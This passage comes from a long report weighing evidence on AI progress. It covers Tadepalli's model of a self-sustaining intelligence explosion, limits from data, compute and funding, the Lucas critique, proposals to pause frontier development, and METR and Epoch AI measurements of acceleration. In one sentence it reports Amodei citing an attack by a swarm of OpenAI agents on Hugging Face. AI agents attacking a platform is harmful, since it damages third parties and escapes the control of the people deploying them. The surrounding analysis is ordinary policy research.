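*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates whether this loop could sustain itself if a developer had a fixed number of chips and human researchers. The model divides AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks, so it rises when AI does a task better or with less computing power.

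Both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI systems get through their own tasks ever faster, but the tasks that only people can do hold up the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. The acceleration sustains itself only if both of these ratios are greater than 1:

- efficiency returns = g_ν / g_R
- capability returns = k × s × g_h / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

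Here g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency and g_R is the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli sets g_ν at 0.92 and g_R at 0.86 in logarithmic units, or about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold growth a year. These values give efficiency returns of 1.07.

For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023 (g_h), and attributes 46 percent of that growth to software (s). Tadepalli estimates k, which describes how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer, from the time people took on 96 METR tasks. The estimate implies that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could still do. σ measures how easily progress on one research task can substitute for progress on another. With σ at 0.61, capability returns are 3.45.

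All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them, only the capability condition in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

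Efficiency was the weaker of the two margins in 80 percent of the simulations. Published estimates of its growth vary more than those for any other input, and the four that Tadepalli combines range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration could start slowly. At the central estimate of 1.07 for returns, the model's long-run formula implies that each doubling of cumulative research takes only about 5 percent less time than the last. The eleventh doubling would still take about 62 percent as long as the first. A planner could easily mistake the early part of the acceleration for a steady trend. If returns were 2, each doubling would take half as long as the last, and the change would soon be obvious.

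Falling prices can be a misleading early sign because they reflect cheaper hardware and price competition as well as better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. If better algorithms explained all of that, efficiency returns would be about 3. But Tadepalli uses a price-based estimate that removes the effect of hardware, and it is only 3.2-fold a year.

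The model has some large gaps. It includes the computing power used to run AI researchers but not the computing power used for their experiments. It excludes the complete automation of research and does not separately represent AI with better research judgement than any person. It also assumes that METR's test tasks vary in length roughly as real AI research tasks do. The model shows that a self-sustaining acceleration is plausible on recent data, but the data do not support a precise forecast.

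Stronger evidence, such as METR's measurement of acceleration at Anthropic, would come from inside the laboratories. The clearest sign would be a laboratory whose progress keeps speeding up while its staff and chips stay the same. Both have been growing quickly, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress comes from the loop.

### Limits on data and training time

One argument for a slowdown is that the inputs that have driven progress so far may run short. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum essay, argues that the shortage is worse than it looks because many new models activate only part of their network for each token. These sparse models use computing power more efficiently, but training a very sparse one most efficiently may require about six times as much text for each active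 parameter.

By the essay's estimate, a training run at the scale possible in 2026 would ideally use 400 trillion tokens. Two leading models of 2025 had datasets of 36 and 40 trillion tokens. Developers can repeat text about five times with little loss, which brings the supply to 200 trillion. A run at the scale expected for 2028 would need 1,400 trillion.

If text runs short, developers can generate data. Training a model repeatedly on unselected output from earlier models can make it worse, but Genewein and colleagues describe several better methods, including simulations and training on a model's most carefully worked answers. They also report that the later stages of training, which often rely on artificial tasks, have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. That shift could be an early sign that text is running short, but developers may have made it because those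 stages bring larger gains.

Training time has a more definite limit. Epoch AI finds that the time developers spend training frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer could get a better result by starting later with better chips and algorithms. If the trend continues, frontier training runs would reach that limit around 2027, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 2025 to 2029.

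Longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If training compute grows fourfold a year and longer runs account for a factor of 1.4, growth would fall to about 2.9-fold a year once runs stopped getting longer. Developers could avoid the slowdown by using more chips at once, but that would cost more and require larger data centres.

### Limits on money, power and construction

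*Slowdown After 2028* puts the cost of a leading training system at about $5 billion in 2024 and $22 to 28 billion in 2026. At that growth rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The essay calls the 2030 figure unrealistic unless AI is a transformative commercial success by then. Once funding stops growing, training compute can grow only as fast as chips become cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. At the lower rate, repeating the roughly 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028 would take until about 2050.

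One reader replied with an estimate nearer 1.56-fold, assuming that chip output would keep growing 1.3-fold a year and hardware efficiency 1.2-fold. Another expected that a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 would not become obvious in AI progress until 2031 or 2032, because developers take time to learn to use their latest hardware well. If so, a planner could see the slowdown coming in investment plans two or three years before it showed up in benchmarks.

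Slower investment would not stop progress by itself. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, hardware performance per dollar 1.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. Without growth in investment, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of about 11-fold, provided algorithms kept improving at the same rate. Their progress might slow, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments.

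Construction times could slow compute growth even while investors are willing to pay. In 2025, Epoch AI compared how long different projects take from planning to use. A developer can rent a small number of chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A new data centre takes one to two years. Very large ones, which may need more than a gigawatt of electricity and their own power plants, take two to three years, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Longer projects also delay the next investment, because investors are unlikely to commit hundreds of billions of dollars before seeing returns from the previous one.

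Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. OpenAI had roughly $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this to around 2035. The later date implies average growth of about 1.5-fold a year.

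The figure of one year for each tenfold increase in investment is rough. Epoch AI's lead times rise by two to three years as investment grows from $30 million to $30 billion, or 8 to 12 months per tenfold increase. Elsewhere in the same analysis, Epoch treats eight months as the baseline and four as plausible. Projects can also go faster than usual, as when xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

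Recent compute growth does not show whether the estimate still holds. Genewein and colleagues report that the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, but this is an average over the past decade, so a recent slowdown would barely change it. The estimate also concerns a laboratory's total compute, not just the compute used in its training runs. Epoch AI expected that developers could keep increasing their training runs fivefold a year for another one or two years by devoting a larger share of their chips to training, so continued growth in training runs through 2026 would be consistent with its forecast. A better test is whether the total compute owned or rented by the leading laboratories grows more slowly in 2026 and 2027 than the 2.2-fold rate of 2025.

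### What could cause a plateau

More money or time would relieve most of these shortages, so they are more likely to slow progress than stop it. A plateau would require an obstacle that extra computing power could not overcome. Genewein and colleagues suggest that evaluation could be one. To train a model, developers need a way to tell good work from bad, which becomes harder when the work is better than anything people can produce. Self-improvement could then stall or go wrong. Progress could also plateau if models trained mainly on human ideas cannot form new concepts from raw data.

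| Limit | Effect on the trend | What a planner might see first |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Lower slope in pretraining | Developers repeat more data and move compute to later training stages |
| Training time | One fall in the growth rate, around 2027 | The longest runs approach nine months |
| Capital | Much lower slope once funding levels off | Laboratories and their suppliers stop raising spending plans |
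| Power and construction | Slope that falls further as projects grow | Opening dates slip for gigawatt data centres and chip factories |
| Evaluation | Possible plateau | Progress continues in mathematics and code, where computers can check answers, but fades elsewhere |

### Whether AI labour can replace computing power

The arguments for acceleration and slowdown conflict most directly over whether AI labour can make up for scarce computing power. A laboratory with millions of AI systems doing research would still have to test their ideas, and tests of large models use many chips. If the systems can make up for the shortage, for instance by choosing better experiments, progress could accelerate even as compute growth slows. Otherwise, most of them would spend their time waiting for chips to run their experiments.

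The effect of adding research labour depends heavily on how easily labour can substitute for compute. Under Ryan Greenblatt's formula for software progress, a hundredfold increase in research labour on the same chips makes progress about 13 times as fast. If research requires labour and compute in fixed proportions, and compute is already the scarcer of the two, the same increase has no effect. Tadepalli notes that published estimates range from fixed proportions to easy substitution.

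The order of events also matters. If AI research becomes self-sustaining while compute is still growing quickly, a later fall in investment may do little to stop it. If investment levels off first, laboratories would have fewer chips for experiments and for running AI systems that do research, and the acceleration might never begin.

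## The case that the trend depends on human decisions

Predictions that progress will speed up or slow down on its own both assume that developers will keep trying to build better models. Some people doubt that planners can take this for granted. The measured trends come from years in which developers kept investing and governments let them, so the data contain little evidence about what would happen if developers stopped investing or governments stepped in to stop them.

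### Decisions behind the trend

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes how growth in computing power depends on companies repeatedly deciding to reinvest. Even if growth has been steady so far, companies could decide not to reinvest next time.

Forecasters generally acknowledge that the trend depends on human decisions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extends its capability trend from 2025 to October 2028, a gain of 1.65 units on its own scale, but warns that the method ignores what drives the trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, attributes most of its uncertainty to possible changes in the trend and to doubts about how well its results apply outside the tests. It lists training models to act as agents, the scaling of compute, and the automation of AI research as possible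 causes of a change, but does not list laws or voluntary pauses.

Skill at spotting trends can make forecasts worse when a trend reverses. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested language models on the early part of 50 simulated epidemics, in which infections grew exponentially until an intervention reversed the growth. Models with higher scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index made worse long-range forecasts. They recognised the exponential growth and raised their highest estimates to match, but left their lowest estimates unchanged. On series that grew linearly before a similar drop, the more capable models did better, as usual. If human forecasters make the same mistake, extrapolating a time horizon, which grows exponentially, is riskier than extrapolating a capability index that rises in a straight line.

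### The Lucas critique

Economists faced a similar problem in the 1970s. Their statistical models forecast the near future well, and governments had begun to use them to choose policies. The models implied that a country could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted higher inflation. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that a model's success in short-term forecasting was no evidence that it could predict the effects of a new policy. The relationship between inflation and unemployment had held while firms and workers did not expect high inflation. Once they expected it, they would set prices and wages accordingly, and the gain in employment would disappear.

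Lucas writes the standard model as y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t)), where y is the state of the economy, x is policies and other outside influences, e is random shocks, and θ is a set of numbers economists estimate from past data. To compare two policies, economists changed x and kept θ the same. But θ reflects how households and firms make decisions, which depends partly on the policies they expect, so a new policy changes θ too.

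One of Lucas's examples is household spending. Suppose households have learned that increases in income are often temporary, so after a raise they make about half of the eventual increase in their spending in the first year and about three quarters by the second. A model of their past behaviour would forecast the same gradual response to a new state benefit. But if the government announces that the benefit is permanent, and households believe it, they will increase their spending at once.

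Lucas also argued that such models forecast well because forecasters kept correcting them for recent errors and gave old data little weight. This works over short periods even if θ drifts. Suppose a capability index rises 14 points a year, and this growth rate shifts at random by about 2 points each year. A one-year forecast will typically be wrong by about 2 points, but a five-year forecast will be wrong by about 15, which is more than a year of progress. Frequent updates keep the one-year error small but do little to reduce the five-year error. A ban on training would be a single large change, and a record of small random changes would not help anyone predict it.

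### How much of the critique applies to AI

The critique applies most directly to growth rates that people choose, such as the fourfold annual increase in training compute. It applies much less to scaling laws, because a model's loss at a given amount of training compute does not depend on what its developer expects the government to do. Lucas allows for such cases in a footnote, where he writes that drift caused by technological change need not come from people's reactions to policy. Algorithmic progress falls in between, because it depends both on technical luck and on how many researchers and chips companies assign to it.

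Developers would also react to a rule before it took effect. A company that expected a ban in six months would have a reason to start its largest training run sooner, so progress could run ahead of the trend before the ban and behind it afterwards. A company would probably keep its research staff through a pause it expected to last three months, but it might reassign them if it believed the ban was permanent. The effects of a short voluntary pause are therefore a poor guide to those of a long compulsory one.

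Economists have found that the Lucas critique matters less when policy changes are small. *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* reports that US monetary policymakers changed their behaviour over several decades, yet statistical tests often found no break in models that ignored the change. The paper attributes this to the policy shifts being modest and the models not being very sensitive to them. By analogy, a rule that adds a few weeks of safety testing might leave the AI trend usable, while an industry-wide pause would not.

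In an interview with the Richmond Fed, the economist Eric Leeper describes two unhelpful reactions to Lucas's critique. Some economists concluded that they could no longer analyse policy, and others became too confident in new models built from individual decisions. Leeper would rather ask which parts of a model economists can still trust after an unexpected policy change.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, partly accounts for human decisions by treating investment as one. Investment buys effective compute, which automates more tasks. Automation raises economic output, which affects how much people save and invest in AI. In the model, investment can therefore fall if AI brings smaller returns than expected, whereas a trend line would continue. A planner would still have to judge separately how likely a government is to stop development on safety grounds.

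### A forecast with a condition attached

Forecasters can also account for human decisions by making their forecasts conditional on them. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in November 2026 that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They use the term roughly to mean AI good enough at research that a company would rather rely entirely on it than have a team of the best human researchers with no AI.

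Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had put the chance of this happening by November below 4 percent. Their simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and a fuller model that they adjusted to match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027. All these methods start from progress that companies made while they were free to continue, and none estimates the chance that somebody will stop it.

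A planner who drops the condition can get the wrong probability. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 is 60 percent if nobody substantially slows development and 10 percent if somebody does, and that the chance of such a slowdown is 25 percent. The overall chance is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 10, or 47.5 percent. An employer planning for 2028 needs this overall figure and would be overconfident if it used 60 percent. But an official deciding whether to impose a slowdown needs the 60 percent figure, because it is the chance without one.

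The condition also affects how to judge the forecast later. If companies pause in early 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher appears, the forecast has not failed. A reader who remembers only the year would count it as a mistake and might trust the forecasters less about what happens when the pause ends.

Lifland and colleagues do not want the condition to hold, and in the same post they call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development. Repeating the date alone could make the outcome sound inevitable, but they published the forecast partly to persuade people to prevent it.

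### Who wants to slow the frontier

Many of the people who build frontier models want at least the option of slowing down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic. They warn that AI research may soon be automated and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They do not ask for an immediate slowdown, and they note that the tools for one do not yet exist. The statement is therefore stronger evidence that a slowdown has become a serious possibility than that one is imminent.

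Amodei (2026) went further that September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Current models are far more useful for that research, so Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei also cites recent evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development around the summer, and a recent attack by a swarm of OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face.

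Amodei wants to limit the rate of AI progress without halting training. His plan begins with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on the limits and on safety standards, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei's November essay, which also disclosed Anthropic's delay of its next training run, turns the plan into principles for legislation. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that these include mandatory risk assessments, testing and a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. The government could also block a release or an internal training run that presented an unacceptable risk, which would allow a regulator to break the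 trend without a general pause.

The AI Futures Project wants a pause first. Lifland recommends that the United States stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Thomas Larsen, a member of the group, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one year.

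The main disagreement is about how much time safety requires. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Lifland thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. He objects that by racing to lead on safety, the company encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

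Amodei's proposal would mainly reduce the trend's slope, while Lifland's would stop the trend and then let it resume at a much lower slope.

### Why competition might prevent a freeze

Many of the same people also explain why a freeze might not happen. *Pacing the Frontier* says that companies and countries are under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic argues in its scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Amodei objects to a general pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

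Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, questions whether competition always leads to a race. In one example, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, the country has a reason to race too, since winning lowers the risk from 60 to 50 percent. But if the rival is going slowly, racing raises the risk from 10 to 50 percent, so the country may prefer to go slowly as well. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

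The numbers are only an illustration, but if real incentives are similar, both a race and a mutual slowdown could be stable. A trend measured during a race would then be of little use for predicting progress once the two sides' expectations of each other changed. However, Carlsmith warns that a government that does not believe in the risk may race whatever its rivals do, and worries that an international slowdown could concentrate power over AI.

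A government might find a freeze hard to enforce. *How to pace the US frontier*, by Lifland and colleagues, considers a rule that would make companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. That would prevent frontier training, but companies could generate training data before the rule began and keep improving the efficiency of existing models. They might also pay an outside firm to produce data, or save customers' conversations to train on later. Lifland and colleagues would ban the last two practices and rely on auditors and whistleblowers to catch violations. Enforcing an international agreement would also require finding computing power that its members had hidden.

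Governments have nevertheless restricted other technologies with large potential benefits, including nuclear power and human genetic engineering. AI also depends on advanced chips made in a few factories, which gives regulators a physical product to control. A freeze is therefore more feasible than competitive pressure alone would suggest, though these points don't help predict whether or when governments will choose one.

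### When the leader pauses

A pause by one company delays the frontier only until a rival catches up. Suppose developer A is two months ahead of developer B, both progress at the same speed, and A stops completely for three months. The table shows each level in months of progress from A's starting position.

| Months since the pause began | Developer A | Developer B | Frontier | Frontier without the pause |
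|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

B reaches A's level after two months and then advances the frontier. The frontier remains two months behind its old path, while A has lost three months and is a month behind B. If A had paused for only one month, the frontier would have been delayed by one month and A would still lead. In general, the frontier's delay is the shorter of A's pause and A's lead.

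Small leads limit how much a single company can slow AI progress by stopping. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the leader stopped for a year, it might delay the frontier by only a few months. It would also fall well behind, which gives it a strong reason not to stop for that long.

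The calculation changes if the follower depends on the leader. Suppose B learns much of what it knows from A's models and progresses at half speed while A is idle. B would then need four months to close the two-month gap, so a three-month pause by A would delay the frontier by the full three months. If B instead sped up, perhaps by hiring A's researchers, the delay would be less than two months.

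### Rules that bind every developer

A rule that stopped every developer for three months would delay the frontier by three months, however small the leader's advantage. They would all keep their relative positions, so the leader would have less to lose by complying. This is the main reason people who fear a race ask for regulation instead of voluntary restraint.

A national rule falls short of this, because the delay then depends on the country's lead over the best foreign developer. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the United States is about four to eight months ahead of China. They expect China to need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. That implies Chinese progress would slow to between one third and two thirds of its usual speed.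 On this estimate, an American halt of up to a year would delay the world's frontier by the full length of the halt. If China instead kept its usual speed, a year-long halt would delay the frontier by only four to eight months.

Lifland and colleagues think an international agreement could gain years or even decades, though more governments would have to agree to it and keep to it. If it collapsed, it could also leave a large overhang of computing power. For that case, they propose "mutually assured compute destruction".

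## Whether the measured trends have held

A planner who extends a trend assumes that progress will continue at about the same rate. Forecasters can now check that assumption against seven years of time-horizon data and several years of index scores.

### METR's time horizons since 2019

METR first published its trend in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons explained 98 percent of their variation. METR extended the line and predicted that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

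A working month is about 167 hours, or 200 times as long as 50 minutes. Going from 50 minutes to a working month takes between seven and eight doublings. At seven months per doubling, that would happen around August 2029, or around November 2027 if each doubling takes 131 days, the rate since 2023 that Tadepalli uses.

METR suspected from the start that growth in time horizons had sped up. In July 2025, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* suggested that they may have doubled every four months in 2024. METR revised its tests in early 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones, and its estimate of recent growth rose. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post about the revision, estimates that time horizons now grow about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), up from threefold before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months).

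*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, from November 2026. The new tests include more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than those in the old tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A doubling time of about four months therefore describes software tasks with checkable answers, and nobody has shown that it holds for other work.

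Two outside researchers have reanalysed METR's data. One of them, ErnestScribbler (2026), examined the human completion times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR treats these times as exact, even when they come from a few attempts or an educated guess. Allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. However, counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons themselves by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

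*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that equal multiples of the time horizon are not equal steps in difficulty. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 50 minutes in February 2025, so frontier models probably left the range where gains were easier in late 2024. The uneven difficulty may explain some of the apparent speed-up in 2024, but it cannot explain the rapid growth since then.

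### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) describes a more formal test using four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon, so a constant doubling time appears as a straight line, and acceleration means that the doubling time has become shorter.

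Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, which represents a constant rate. Another used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third allowed one break at the date that best fit the data. The other five allowed for gradual acceleration, ranging from a curve with a slowly rising slope to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

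A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI compared the curves on data not used to fit them. For the capabilities index, it fitted all eight curves to results up to June 2024 and measured how far their predictions were from later results. It then added the next result and repeated the process. Its main score, chosen before running the test, was the average error over the six months after each cutoff.

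More frequent releases can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, including one that filled in daily values between record-setting models. It reached the same main conclusions each time. It also dropped individual results, or blocks of them, to test whether the ranking of the curves depended on a few models.

| Measure | First forecast made from data up to | Evidence of acceleration |
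|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | June 2024 | Strong |
| METR time horizon (logarithm) | January 2024 | Strong |
| Combined mathematics index | September 2024 | Strong |
| WeirdML V2 index | January 2025 | None |

On the three measures that accelerated, the separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall. Reasoning models made a one-off jump, then improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several gradually accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate. This uncertainty matters a great deal for long-range plans, because a straight line and a hyperbola can give similar forecasts for six months and very different ones after three years.

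The winning curve also depends on separating reasoning models from other models, which forecasters could not have done before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Someone who fitted a line in mid-2024 would have had no reason to expect a second, higher line. Epoch AI adds that the arrival of reasoning models coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more computing power per answer, so the test cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

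WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools. Developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions, which may be why progress on WeirdML did not speed up. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break in the trend. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have tried hardest to improve their models.

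As of November 2026, the frontier on the capabilities index had risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, more than double the 6 points a year of non-reasoning models. Growth in chip purchases slowed, however. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that buyers added each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 but only 2.5-fold a year from 2024. Someone who had forecast AI progress from chip sales alone would have expected it to slow.

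### What METR found at Anthropic

Published scores can miss a recent acceleration because developers use their newest models internally before releasing them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on data from inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the work, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

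*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the evaluators also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and learned when most employees had access to each one. This let them put internal and public models on the same timeline. They did not ask to test the unreleased models themselves.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic was making roughly two years of progress, at the old rate, each year.

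The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. When METR varied the assumption about difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa. The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains why this problem is hard to avoid. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but no measure of AI capability has units known to be equal in this way. If the units at the top of an index represent smaller gains than those lower down, steady progress will look like acceleration.

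When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to a factor of 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks, as Bot Mutiny reports. Part of the 1.4 may also come from starting the baseline in March 2024, half a year before the first reasoning models. If the frontier rose at 6 points a year until September 2024 and 14 points a year afterwards, its average rate up to October 2025 was about 11.5 points a year. Continuing at 14 points a year after October 2025 would then look like an acceleration by a factor of 1.2. If METR used the same baseline for all developers, its data give only weak evidence of a new speed-up since October 2025.

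It is also unclear whether Anthropic's rate of improvement has changed permanently or its models made a single jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone would fit a jump at the release of Claude Mythos with the same rate before and after it, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they kept improving at the faster rate. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the data well. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which makes any later increase look larger.

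METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, but considers this estimate very uncertain. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause, and that staff had no consensus on AI's share.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) checks whether the estimate is plausible. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She calculates that if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, researchers must be finding better algorithms two to three times as fast, because training compute also contributes to progress and its growth did not speed up. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so their own work must have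 become roughly four to nine times as fast, or perhaps ten times once the easiest ideas are gone. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that AI made them about 12 times as fast. This agreement gives the estimate some support but is not strong evidence, since METR itself treated the polls as very loose and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

Outsiders cannot check the most important parts of the assessment. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR writes that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and the reasons for attributing most of the recent acceleration to AI. During the project Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing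 power between capabilities and safety, and one member of METR's team received and declined a job offer from the company, as Bot Mutiny notes. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Such access is still unusual. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that most information about frontier AI and its risks comes from the companies themselves. A planner can rely somewhat on the measured acceleration, because METR published the scores and others have refitted them. Relying on the 80 percent figure requires much more trust in METR's judgement.

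### The sigmoid hypothesis

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, read METR's data very differently. In February 2026 they argued that a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, fits the time horizons at least as well as an exponential. They used METR's results for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

where h is the time horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and position of the curve. In the best fit, the bend falls on 6 June 2025. Before a bend of this kind, each month adds more to the horizon than the month before it. Afterwards, each month adds less.

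To see how small the early difference from an exponential can be, suppose the horizon starts at one hour and doubles every six months. If E is the exponential's value and L is the ceiling, a sigmoid with the same early growth has the value L × E / (L + E):

| Months | Exponential | Sigmoid with a ceiling of 64 hours | Sigmoid with a ceiling of 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 h | 59 min | 56 min |
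| 6 | 2 h | 1 h 56 min | 1 h 47 min |
| 12 | 4 h | 3 h 46 min | 3 h 12 min |
| 18 | 8 h | 7 h 7 min | 5 h 20 min |
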